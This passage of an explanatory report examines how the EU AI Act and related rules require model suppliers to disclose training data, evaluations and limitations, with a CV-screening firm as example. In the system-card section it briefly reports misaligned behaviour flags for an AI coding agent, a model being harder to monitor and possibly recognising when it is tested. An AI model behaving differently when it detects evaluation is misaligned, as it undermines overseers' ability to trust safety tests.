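The forum reasoned that nobody yet knew how to evaluate foundation models properly, largely because suppliers revealed so little about them. The proposal also suited its backers, since European companies competing with larger American ones had much to gain from rules that rewarded openness. Even so, it would have helped the screening firm investigate the people who rated answers in post-training as a possible cause of the low scores for career gaps.

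### November: the talks stall

The Spanish presidency circulated a draft of obligations for suppliers in early November, including extra ones for "high-impact" models. Parliament's lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, responded with criteria for identifying such models. Both documents leaked to the press. According to press reports, a technical meeting on 10 November broke down. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives left early.

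Later that month the three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper. Reuters saw a copy, and TRT World's *Italy, France and Germany reach agreement on future AI regulation* carried its report. Commitments would be voluntary but binding on any supplier, large or small, that signed up. There would be no sanctions at first, though the EU could introduce them if violations came to light after a certain period, and a European authority would monitor compliance. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, argued that Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology if it wanted to play in the "top AI league". The governments also argued that exempting small European suppliers from the rules could make customers trust those suppliers less.

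The paper called its approach "mandatory self-regulation". It would have required a model card for every foundation model, with the information needed to understand how the model works, what it can do and what its limits are. In the version that circulated in the press, the governments gave examples from existing industry practice: the number of parameters, intended uses and potential limitations, the results of bias studies, and red-teaming for security.

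This is a better list of what a developer might want to know than the minimum list that became Annex XII, because it covers a model's weaknesses. But its items were only examples, suppliers' own best practice would have determined the content, and a supplier that wrote a useless model card would at first have faced no penalty. The paper's supporters also didn't dwell on a consequence of regulating only applications, which is that the screening firm has to answer for the entire product and so depends even more on what its supplier tells it.

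### What disclosure would cost

Opponents of binding rules relied heavily on the argument that compliance would be expensive, usually without saying which requirements were. Stanford CRFM challenged them to name those requirements in a compromise proposal it published as the talks entered their last days. The proposal called for a public transparency report for every commercially offered foundation model, and further duties for models with a demonstrated impact on society. It also estimated the marginal cost of each item, meaning the work beyond what a supplier already does for itself or its clients.

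Stanford CRFM rated 13 of the report's 16 items as "minimal cost". These included the model's capabilities and limitations, which it called basic information that suppliers should already be giving to the companies that use their models. They also included evaluations, which suppliers already run for business reasons. It rated the training data sources, the summary of that data, and the risks and measures against them as "some cost". Disclosing data sources might require legal review because it could expose the supplier to claims.

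These estimates were informal judgements. Stanford CRFM left out the cost of lawyers, acknowledged that it lacked some practical context, and warned that much would depend on how officials interpreted each requirement. For data sources, legal exposure may well have been the larger cost. But no supplier's paper cited here gives its own figures, so the estimates remain the most specific evidence on cost. They suggest that cost was a weak reason for withholding a model's limitations from developers.

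For red-teaming, Stanford CRFM proposed that suppliers of high-impact models report the results to the AI Office and publish their policy on how the model should behave, its performance on a set of risk categories and their procedures for managing risk. The researchers complained of "pervasive opacity", but they did not propose giving developers the detailed findings. They described the plan as common ground between the negotiators, not as their own ideal.

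### The last draft and the deal

The presidency's last published draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), is dated 28 November, ten days before the deal. The presidency told the other governments that the draft contained "only very limited obligations". It had one list of information for the authorities' technical file and another for developers. The definition of "downstream provider", the company entitled to the second list, was still a placeholder.

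The authorities' list included evaluation results, adversarial testing, and adaptations such as alignment and RLHF, while the developers' list had none of these. Today's division was therefore already in place by late November. At that stage, however, every supplier had to evaluate its model, and the items on testing and RLHF applied to every supplier where relevant. In the final Act, the evaluation duty and those detailed items apply only to models with systemic risk.

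Developers also lost some information about training data. The draft entitled them to datasheets giving the type and provenance of the data, any curation, the number of data points, "their scope and main characteristics", and how the supplier had obtained and selected them. Annex XII kept only type, provenance and curation, although a description of scope might have told the screening firm which languages the data covered. Roughly in exchange, developers gained the number of parameters, which the draft had reserved for the authorities.

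Other changes favoured developers. The draft excused suppliers from providing information that was "already widely available", which could have led to disputes over whether a system card on a website was enough. The final Act has no such exception. The computing threshold for the top tier fell from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, bringing more suppliers under the stricter duties.

The negotiators also dropped a provision that would have required suppliers of general-purpose systems, which are finished products built on a model, to give developers of high-risk systems all the information necessary to meet the high-risk requirements. Under a footnote, suppliers that wanted to rule out high-risk uses would have had to tell deployers about the limits and provide technical means of enforcing them, such as making the system refuse certain prompts. This was a much better answer to the Article 4c problem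 than a good-faith test, because it is easier to check whether a system refuses a prompt than what its supplier intended. The provision might not have covered the screening firm, which rents a model rather than a finished system.

The table compares the main texts. It omits the Commission's 2021 proposal and the Council's 2022 position because neither listed any of these items for foundation models. The October column relies on the European AI Forum's summary.

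| Subject | Parliament, June 2023 | Presidency, October 2023 | Presidency, 28 November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sources, and a summary of copyrighted material, made public | Training process documented | Detailed datasheets for developers; public summary of content | Kept for developers: type, provenance, curation. Moved to the authorities: amount, scope, selection. Kept: public summary |
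| Capabilities and limitations | Public description, with benchmark results | Benchmark evaluation documented | "Good understanding" for developers; evaluation results for the authorities | Kept both. Dropped: public description |
| Red-team results | Results of internal and external testing made public | Internal results documented by all suppliers; external red-teaming for very capable models | Testing measures described in the authorities' file | Moved to the AI Office, for systemic-risk models only |
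| RLHF | No separate item | No separate item | Described in the authorities' file | Specific item on alignment moved to the AI Office, for systemic-risk models only |
| Safety measures | Public account of risks, measures and remaining risks | No separate item | Duty to mitigate systemic risks; nothing specific for developers | Kept: duty to mitigate systemic risks, reported to the AI Office. Dropped: public account |

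The Act of 2024 left out Parliament's Article 28a. It requires the builder of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to set out the necessary information and assistance in a written agreement, and it lets the AI Office recommend voluntary template terms. It does not cancel unfair terms that a large supplier imposes on a small developer. The screening firm can insist on an agreement, but the supplier will usually draft it.

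### Whose arguments prevailed

Parliament and its allies succeeded in having the law itself oblige suppliers to inform developers. The Council gave up the Article 4c disclaimer and the plan to leave the substance to implementing acts, and the three governments did not get voluntary commitments in place of legal duties. They got a method they could accept, a code of practice that suppliers help to draft.

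In Article 53(1)(b), the requirement that the information enable developers to comply with the Act closely resembles the Council's Article 4b(5), and the reference to capabilities and limitations resembles Parliament's annex. The presidency confirmed in its November note that it had merged elements of the two positions.

Google's influence is harder to establish. The October report, as the European AI Forum described it, had suppliers document the results of internal red-teaming. By 28 November the corresponding item was a description of "the measures put in place" for adversarial testing. This is close to what Google had requested, and the wording stayed in the Act. The sequence is consistent with successful lobbying, but no public document shows who asked for the change. Google also lost several points. The negotiators kept a computing threshold, and suppliers in the top tier must include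 evaluation results in the authorities' file.

The European AI Forum got part of what it proposed. The Act treats many open models more leniently and requires closed suppliers to give developers documentation. But the information about RLHF goes to the authorities, and the annex doesn't mention the people who rate the answers. The calls for independent audits before release and for a public register of foundation models failed.

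Secrecy and security are plausible reasons for keeping red-team findings from developers, but they don't explain why the minimum list omits ordinary limitations. Parliament wanted to publish these limitations, the three governments put them in their model card, and Stanford CRFM rated them as almost free to disclose. The negotiators most likely thought the open test already covered them. If so, a supplier that cites the annex to justify saying nothing about its model's weaknesses is relying on a gap that none of the parties is on record as wanting.

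## Writing the training-data summary

The summary of training content is the only document that Article 53 requires every supplier to publish. The CV-screening firm can read it before choosing a model, without signing a contract. It also covers some subjects that the Model Documentation Form reserves for the authorities, including the languages in the data.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains 34 paragraphs of guidance and the template that suppliers must use. The Commission designed the summary mainly for rights holders, who can't enforce their copyright without knowing what data suppliers used. But it also hopes that developers will use the summary to judge how diverse the data is and to take measures against discrimination.

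### The template, field by field

Suppliers must describe the data from every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. They can leave out material that the model only reads while in use, such as documents it retrieves to answer a question, unless the model also learns from it.

| Field | What the supplier enters | Threshold or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact versions, date on the EU market, and any model it modified to make this one | None |
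| Types and amounts of data | Text, images, audio, video, with a general description of each | Text: under 1 billion, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion tokens. Images: under 1 million, 1 million to 1 billion, or more. Audio and video: under 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million, or more |
| Overall characteristics | Date of the newest data; languages, especially official EU languages; regional or demographic features | Regional and demographic features only if relevant, practicable and readily available |
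| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset; general description of the rest | "Large" means over 3% of all the public data of that type used in training, after filtering |
| Licensed datasets | Whether the supplier bought licences from rights holders, and for which types of data | No names |
| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known; otherwise a general description | No names if not publicly known |
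| Crawled web content | Names, purposes and behaviour of the crawlers; dates; kinds of website; a list of domains | Top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies: top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower |
| User data | Whether the supplier trained on conversations with the model or data from its other products, and which products | Excludes data that customers supply for fine-tuning |
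| Synthetic data | Names of the models on the market that generated it; information about any others | Excludes AI used to clean or label data |
| Other sources | Description of, for example, data that paid workers labelled | None |
| Processing | Measures to respect opt-outs from text and data mining, and to remove illegal content | No trade secrets |

The Commission varied the required level of detail by type of source to protect trade secrets. Suppliers must disclose the most about public datasets and the least about licensed ones, because the rights holders signed those licences themselves. Suppliers don't have to reveal the proportions of their sources. These rules make sense for rights holders but don't help developers much. If a supplier licensed a million CVs from a job site, the screening firm would see only a tick beside "text".

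The domain list has caused the most trouble, and MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* concerns its scope. The rule covers only pages that the supplier crawled itself or had someone crawl on its behalf. On the natural reading, a supplier that crawled two million domains ranks them by the amount of content it took and lists the top 200,000. But Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a supplier can take most of its web text from there without listing any of those domains.

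The template doesn't require suppliers to name individual works, which the European Commission thought would go beyond a "summary". It recommends that suppliers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that isn't on the list, but suppliers can refuse.

### Filling in three fields

Suppose the screening firm's supplier trained its model on 4 trillion tokens of public text: 3.2 trillion from a web archive, 700 billion from a collection of computer code, and 100 billion from about 60 smaller datasets. The 3% threshold is 120 billion tokens, so the supplier must name the web archive and the code collection. It only has to describe the rest in general terms.

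These invented entries would meet the template's requirements and also help a developer:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, all archives published from January 2023 to December 2025 (links attached). We kept pages in 40 languages and removed duplicates and sites that had opted out. Also a public collection of source code, version 2 (link attached), from which we used only permissively licensed files. |
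| Other public datasets | About 60 text datasets, including court decisions in 12 EU languages, school mathematics, and four collections of job adverts and CVs in English and German from 2018 to 2022. The CVs contain personal data. |
| Languages | English 60%, German 6%, French 5%, Spanish 5%, Portuguese 1%. All official EU languages are present, but Irish and Maltese make up less than 0.01% each. |

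The supplier could have written "a range of multilingual datasets" in the second field and "multilingual, including EU languages" in the third. The longer entries would take an engineer perhaps an hour, since the supplier has to know these figures to train the model. From them, the screening firm would learn that the training data may include the public CVs it planned to use as a test, and that the data contains little Portuguese.

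### Updates and modified models

Suppliers must publish the summary by the day the model goes on sale in the EU, on their website and wherever they distribute the model. If they train the model further on data that changes the summary's content, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. One summary can cover several versions only if its content is the same for all of them.

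A developer that becomes a supplier by modifying a model must name the original in its own summary. Readers need the original supplier's summary to learn about the rest of the training data, but that summary may not exist yet. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found this problem with SmolLM3, which Hugging Face had made from an earlier model that the summary did not describe. They weren't sure how to interpret the law in such cases, and did not mark the company down.

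### A detailed summary and a thin one

Apertus 1.5 is an open model from Switzerland, and GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's closed flagship. The table compares the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Field | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | 17 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
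| Languages | More than 1,000, in proportion to their share of web data | "Strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of official EU languages |
| Large public datasets | 18, each with a description and licence | Common Crawl, without dates or versions |
| Private datasets | None | Data from third parties covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
| Crawled content | Box ticked, no details | Crawler named (GPTBot), with dates; kinds of website, but no domains |
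| User data | None | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
| Synthetic data | Box ticked, no details | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models |
| Opt-outs | Removes sites that had opted out by January 2025, including from archives going back to 2013 | Crawler designed to obey robots.txt, the file in which a site tells crawlers what to leave alone |

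The Swiss institute also links to the full list of its pre-training datasets and the code for preparing them, so the screening firm could download and search much of the data. OpenAI's summary is better on crawlers and synthetic data, which the Swiss summary barely covers. *Apertus v1.5*, an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, also noted that the crawler details were missing.

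OpenAI departed from the template in places. The template required a yes or no answer on whether the company had licensed data from rights holders, but OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and described "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives. It also stated that its disclosures on the types and quantities of data would apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", though it would still have to update the summary if it trained a later release on significantly different data.

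The Swiss institute gives away little by naming its datasets, because they are all public and permissively licensed. OpenAI competes on its data and faces lawsuits, but neither fact explains why it left out the dates of the Common Crawl archives, which anyone can download.

### How researchers scored the summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues split the template into 242 points that an assessor can check, such as whether the supplier gives its contact details. They scored each point 0, 0.5 or 1 and weighted it by importance. They then averaged the results into a transparency score, for whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness score, for whether readers can find and understand it.

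In January 2026 they found only four documents labelled as public summaries, none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also assessed a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. The first Apertus summary scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. The Phi-4 document scored 33.3% and 24.5%. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

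The scoring method has weaknesses. One researcher scored each summary and a second checked the scores with the first, so their lack of disagreement is weak evidence of reliability. The researchers also chose the weights themselves. They excluded fields that did not apply from the scores, which helps suppliers with little to declare. Bria AI, which makes image models, scored 94.7% for usefulness partly because it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little. The scores measure how well a supplier completed the template, which is not quite the same as how much a developer can learn from the summary.

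Many suppliers published their summaries shortly before the Commission gained the power to fine them on 2 August 2026. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. A few days after enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported mostly C grades for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. No supplier had named the websites it crawled, and most that used Common Crawl had not said which version.

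By December, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. Six models, all from European developers, earned an A or A+ for transparency. No model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft scored above C+. GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, while Apertus 1.5 received B+ for transparency and A+ for usefulness. The lab could find no summary for another 46 models that it thought needed one. The AI Office had sent formal requests in late August to more than 30 companies without detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

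Some of the missing summaries may exist but be hard to find. The lab had to follow several links to reach some of those it did find, and OpenAI's were on a general help page, separate from its model documentation. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that suppliers use the template's exact title, link to the summary from the model's main page, and state when a field does not apply.

### What the screening firm can learn

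The summary is most useful on languages. The firm can tell from OpenAI's entry that the model was probably trained on a fair amount of Portuguese. But the training data can include many news articles in a language and almost no CVs. The template has no field for the share of text by occupation or type of document, and it requires demographic information only where the supplier has it readily available.

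The summary gives the firm little help in checking whether its own tests are contaminated. A public set of 10,000 graded CVs, at 1,000 tokens each, contains 10 million tokens. In the invented example above, the supplier had to name a dataset only if it was at least 12,000 times that size. The date of the newest data is more useful. If OpenAI collected nothing after 6 August 2026, CVs that applicants wrote later could not have been in Astra's training data. But OpenAI says only that "some data" was collected no later than that date, so the rest could be newer, and a later release could include newer text.

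Even a good summary that names and links to its datasets may not tell a firm much, because the datasets may be poorly documented. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) cites an analysis of 11,682 popular dataset cards on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models and datasets. Only 3.47% described their source data, and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations.

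The template also leaves out the AI models that suppliers use to clean their data. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that these filters can carry stereotypes into the cleaned data and leave some groups less well represented. For example, a filter that discards text with unusual grammar could remove much of what non-native speakers wrote, and the screening firm would have no way of finding out. Hong and colleagues want disclosure rules to cover suppliers' reliance on these models as well as the data.

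Copyright also matters to the firm, because a supplier that loses a lawsuit may have to change or withdraw the model. OpenAI describes how it respects opt-outs and uses a US government list of piracy sites to exclude some sources. The Swiss institute goes further by also skipping about one token in 50 when it trains the model to predict text, which makes it harder for the model to reproduce long passages word for word. Neither account lists what rights holders could sue over. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that none of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits appeared in any summary. Reddit, for example, had sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summaries did not list the domains it had scraped. A source's absence from a summary therefore doesn't show that the supplier didn't use it.

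### Whether suppliers used personal data lawfully

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepted in Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024) that a supplier may be able to train a model on personal data without consent, on the basis of "legitimate interests". But the supplier has to show that it needs the data and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own.

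The opinion also matters to companies that deploy a supplier's model. If the model contains personal data that the supplier processed unlawfully, the company should assess how the supplier developed it, including where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. How thorough the assessment must be depends on the risks. If the model is truly anonymous, the supplier's breach should not make the company's own later processing unlawful, but the Board wants regulators to judge claims of anonymity case by case.

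A training-data summary is a reasonable starting point for this assessment. The firm can see whether the supplier scraped the web, bought private data or trained on its users' conversations. But the summary has no field for the legal basis, and the European Commission states that it does not replace the information suppliers owe people under data protection law. OpenAI says it filters its data to "reduce personal information", which suggests some remains. The firm would have to ask for the supplier's legal analysis or look for it in the privacy policy.

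The UK's data protection regulator examined ten large suppliers under UK law and criticised vague statements in their privacy policies, such as "training data may incidentally include personal data", according to TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026). All ten have made improvements or promised to.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to the state's residents to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover twelve subjects, and some of the questions are more direct than the EU's. A company must state whether its datasets include personal information, whether they include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, and whether it bought or licensed them. It must also explain how the datasets further the system's intended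 purpose, which could interest a developer more than most of the EU fields.

The Californian law does not require a list of domains or a standard template, so summaries from different companies are harder to compare. It also applies further down the supply chain. A developer that fine-tunes a generative model and releases the result to the public may have to publish its own summary, even if its computing use is far below the EU's threshold.

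xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California in December 2025. It argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation and force it to speak, in breach of the US Constitution. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on.

### What rights holders and suppliers are fighting over

Rights holders want the summary to name the works used in training. An author needs evidence that a supplier copied her book before she can sue or negotiate a licence, and a description such as "reference materials" gives her none. Open Future, a think tank, had proposed its own blueprint for the AI Office's template. Its paper *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* welcomes the template's broad scope but objects that the AI Office replaced precise figures for size and composition with approximate ranges.

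Suppliers argue that a detailed summary would reveal trade secrets. The French technology site Génération-NT reports in *Les géants de l'IA défient l'Europe en cachant leurs données d'entraînement* that they have also cited technical difficulty, including an inability to trace every source, but it suspects they mainly fear lawsuits. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reply in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small teams of researchers can complete the template, well-funded companies can too. That is a good answer to the complaint about effort, but it doesn't settle the question of secrecy, because the small teams mostly worked with open data and had no secrets to protect.

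The trade-secret argument is strongest for the domain list, since a competitor could learn from it which parts of the web a rival finds worth crawling. But the Commission considered trade secrets when it drew up the template and still required the list. Fear of lawsuits is a much weaker reason for leaving it out, because the summary's stated purpose is to help rights holders enforce their rights. Suppliers have hardly any reason to withhold the names and versions of public datasets.

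The screening firm would gain little if the rights holders won, because it has no use for 200,000 domain names. It would rather know how much of the data resembles CVs, in which languages, and whether the data includes its test. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) compare rules of this kind to nutrition labels and argue that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. Rights holders and developers need different disclosures, and only developers can promise to keep theirs confidential.

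A supplier could therefore answer the firm's questions privately without publishing anything more. For example, it could search its training data for the firm's test CVs and report whether it found them. This would be an ordinary search and would reveal almost nothing about the rest of the data. The Commission already recommends something similar for rights holders who ask about a domain.

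## Describing capabilities and limitations

A developer can learn what went into a model from a training-data summary, but not how well the model works. Suppliers test this and usually publish the results as scores. A list of scores rarely gives developers the "good understanding" of a model that the AI Act requires.

### How suppliers test a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for marking the answers. Suppliers long used one called SWE-bench Verified to advertise their models' programming skills. It consists of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code, and must change the code to fix the problem. It succeeds if the changed code passes automatic tests that the model can't see. Suppliers run dozens of benchmarks on each model. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, a 2026 paper, counts 40 language benchmark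 scores for Qwen3.5 and 43 benchmark scores for Kimi K2.5.

A model's score also depends on how hard testers try to bring out its best performance, a process called capability elicitation. Testers may reword the instructions, let the model use tools, or fine-tune it on examples of good work. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page documenting the research group's own runs of the benchmark, provides an example. In February 2026, Epoch AI overhauled the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, and the limits on how much text the model could process. When it retested key models, their scores rose significantly.

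Elicitation can also fail. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two attempts to make a model better at judging whether answers were correct. One was to fine-tune GPT-4o on 72 records of how the study's two best human participants had researched questions, and the other was to build a system that checked facts through web searches. Neither helped. A poor score may therefore mean that the model lacks an ability or that nobody found the right way to elicit it. A supplier should say what it tried, so that a developer knows whether further effort is likely to help.

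Suppliers need other tests to find out what a model does badly. To look for invented facts, testers can ask for information that a document doesn't contain, such as the degree of an applicant whose CV doesn't list one. They can place the same fact at different points in a long document and see where the model misses it. They can also ask the same question many times and compare the answers. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) argues that evaluations often ignore this variation between answers. It also objects to marking every answer right or wrong, because the size of an error matters in practice. A CV summary that misspells a street name and one that leaves out ten years of work would each count as one mistake.

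Languages need their own tests, and a translated English benchmark is a poor substitute. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration, point out that translating a test on US civics doesn't make it relevant to German civil servants. Likewise, a translated American CV won't show whether a model understands an *Ausbildung*, the German vocational training with no close American equivalent.

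### What makes a result usable

A developer can use a test result only if it knows enough to judge whether the result applies to its own product.

| What the supplier should state | Why the screening firm needs it |
|---|---|
| Task | Extracting job titles from a CV and ranking applicants are different skills |
| Instructions to the model | The firm will use different ones, which may change the result |
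| Settings and tools | The firm may not be able to afford the same amount of computation, or may not offer the same tools |
| Model version and date | The supplier may have changed the model since the test |
| Sample | The firm can see how many cases there were, where they came from and which ones the supplier left out |
| Uncertainty | A small difference between two scores may be chance |
| Results by subgroup | A good average can hide bad results for one language or group of applicants |
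| Overlap with training data | The model may have remembered the answers |

Instructions matter more than developers might expect. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that, across three deployments, the same rewrite of a description helped in some and did harm in others. It concludes that anyone who stores a result should also record the prompt and deployment.

Restrictions on settings can also limit what a developer can reproduce. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave out "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The screening firm can't use temperature to make its scores more repeatable, so it needs the supplier's figures on consistency.

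Epoch AI's page is a good example of what to report. It describes the prompt, tools, limits and test environment, and includes a dated log of changes. Epoch AI also reports there that 16 of the 500 problems would not run reliably on its systems, and that leaving them out could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points. Suppliers have left out problems too. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, so their published scores came from slightly different sets of problems.

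Suppliers have been worst at reporting overlap between test questions and training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed it. Most of the companies published many evaluations, but often with too little detail for others to repeat them. Disclosure is possible, however. In a correction to its card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic said it had trained the model on the public test questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of reasoning puzzles, as well as on the training questions. It replaced a chart of scores on the public questions with results on questions it had not used in training.

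### Fifty German CVs

Suppose the supplier tests how accurately its model extracts work histories. The model makes a mistake in 4% of 2,000 English CVs and 8% of 50 German ones. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the error rate and *n* the number of CVs. For the German CVs this gives 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 50), or about 7.5 percentage points either way. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 15.5%. For the English CVs the margin is only 0.9 points.

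The simple formula is unreliable with only four errors. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives a range of about 3% to 19%. By either calculation, the model's error rate in German may be the same as in English or several times higher. If its true error rate in German were 4%, it would make four or more mistakes in a sample of 50 about one time in seven.

A supplier could truthfully write that it found "no statistically significant difference between English and German". A reader would probably take this to mean that the model handles both equally well, which the test can't show. The supplier would need about 700 German CVs to bring the margin down to two points, because halving a margin takes four times as many cases. The screening firm also has to check for bias by dividing the German CVs further, for example by sex or age, and 50 CVs are too few for that.

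The margin of error covers only chance variation in which CVs were sampled. If all the German CVs came from engineers, no formula would show that the model does poorly on nurses' CVs, so the supplier also has to say how it chose the sample.

### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

Large samples don't help if the test itself is faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned.

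To check for contamination, OpenAI also gave GPT-5 the problems and their solutions and had it question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem when given only its reference number.

Bad tests lower a model's score, while memorised answers raise it. OpenAI deliberately chose problems that models had failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but it does mean that about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were faulty. By September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models. If it used all 500 problems, Opus 5 failed only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. It may have guessed what the hidden tests required or remembered the answers,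 and the score alone doesn't show which.

OpenAI may have had a motive to discredit the benchmark, because Anthropic's models had led on it for most of its history. But OpenAI's evidence included contamination in its own model, and Epoch AI also rates the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimated that about 30% of those tasks were also broken and withdrew its recommendation. By then, the best models' scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

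### How well scores predict performance in applications

Even a sound benchmark may not measure what a developer's customers want. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four people who maintain software projects in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified to review 296 fixes written by AI models. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency. That adjustment was large because the reviewers accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had adopted.

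METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers revise their work, and that better instructions might have solved many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be smaller today. But a developer who took a 60% score to mean that a model fixes 60% of real problems would have greatly overestimated these models.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* presents a method that estimates a model's missing benchmark results from the ones already known, and the estimates improve as more scores come in. The method is useful for suppliers, but its success also suggests that 43 scores contain far fewer than 43 separate pieces of information.

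Benchmark scores are a weaker guide to performance on practical tasks. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, compared 23 models' results on four common-sense benchmarks with their results on eight tasks that need common sense, such as understanding social situations or the order of events. The benchmarks consistently predicted results on only a narrow subset of the tasks, and revised versions did no better. Dalerci and colleagues tested 39 models on German administrative work and found that the best model changed with the task and that size was a poor predictor of quality.

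In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel (2026) proposes judging agents by predictive validity, meaning how closely their ranking on a test matches their ranking on unfamiliar tasks. Suppliers could report this for their benchmarks, but somebody would have to run the unfamiliar tasks first, which would be expensive. None of these studies covered hiring. They give the screening firm good reason to distrust a general ranking, but no way to work out which model is best for CVs.

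### Two system cards compared

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's documents on GPT-6 Astra, both from September 2026, report that the new model is worse than its predecessor in some ways. Anthropic's card names the areas. Opus 5.5 gave harmful answers to single questions slightly more often than Opus 5, mainly about illegal substances, and did worse in longer conversations about surveillance and influence operations. The card's summary also says that a small drop in the election integrity results was within the margin of error, which helps readers avoid giving it too much weight. But the summary gives little more detail than "slightly" about the size of these changes.

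OpenAI reports in its safety overview that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. A developer would need to know Sol's rate to tell whether Astra's is good. In the system card, OpenAI also acknowledges that Astra's behaviour is harder to monitor than Sol's, and that the company's alignment tests are less informative because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

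These admissions are useful to a company that builds agents. The screening firm is more interested in ordinary failures, such as misread dates, which suppliers tend to report only through scores. TecAdmin reports that in Anthropic's own table, its newer model, Fable 5.2, scores 51.4% on AutomationBench, behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%. It is candid of Anthropic to publish a result that favours a rival, but a developer can't tell from the percentage which tasks the model failed or whether the failures have anything in common.

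### A useful limitations statement and an empty one

For *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) read 100 model cards on Hugging Face and marked whether each card covered a subject in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. The cards often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. The table shows the difference between mentioning a limitation and describing it, using invented figures for a supplier that tested its model on business documents.

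| Subject | Empty | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | The model may sometimes produce inaccurate information. | We asked for facts that were missing from 1,500 documents. The model made one up in 6% of cases (margin 1.2 points). When we told it to answer "not stated" if unsure, this fell to 2% (0.7 points). |
| Languages | Performance may vary by language. | The model got a name or date wrong in 4% of 2,000 English documents and 9% of 700 German ones (margins 0.9 and 2.1 points). All were originals, not translations. |
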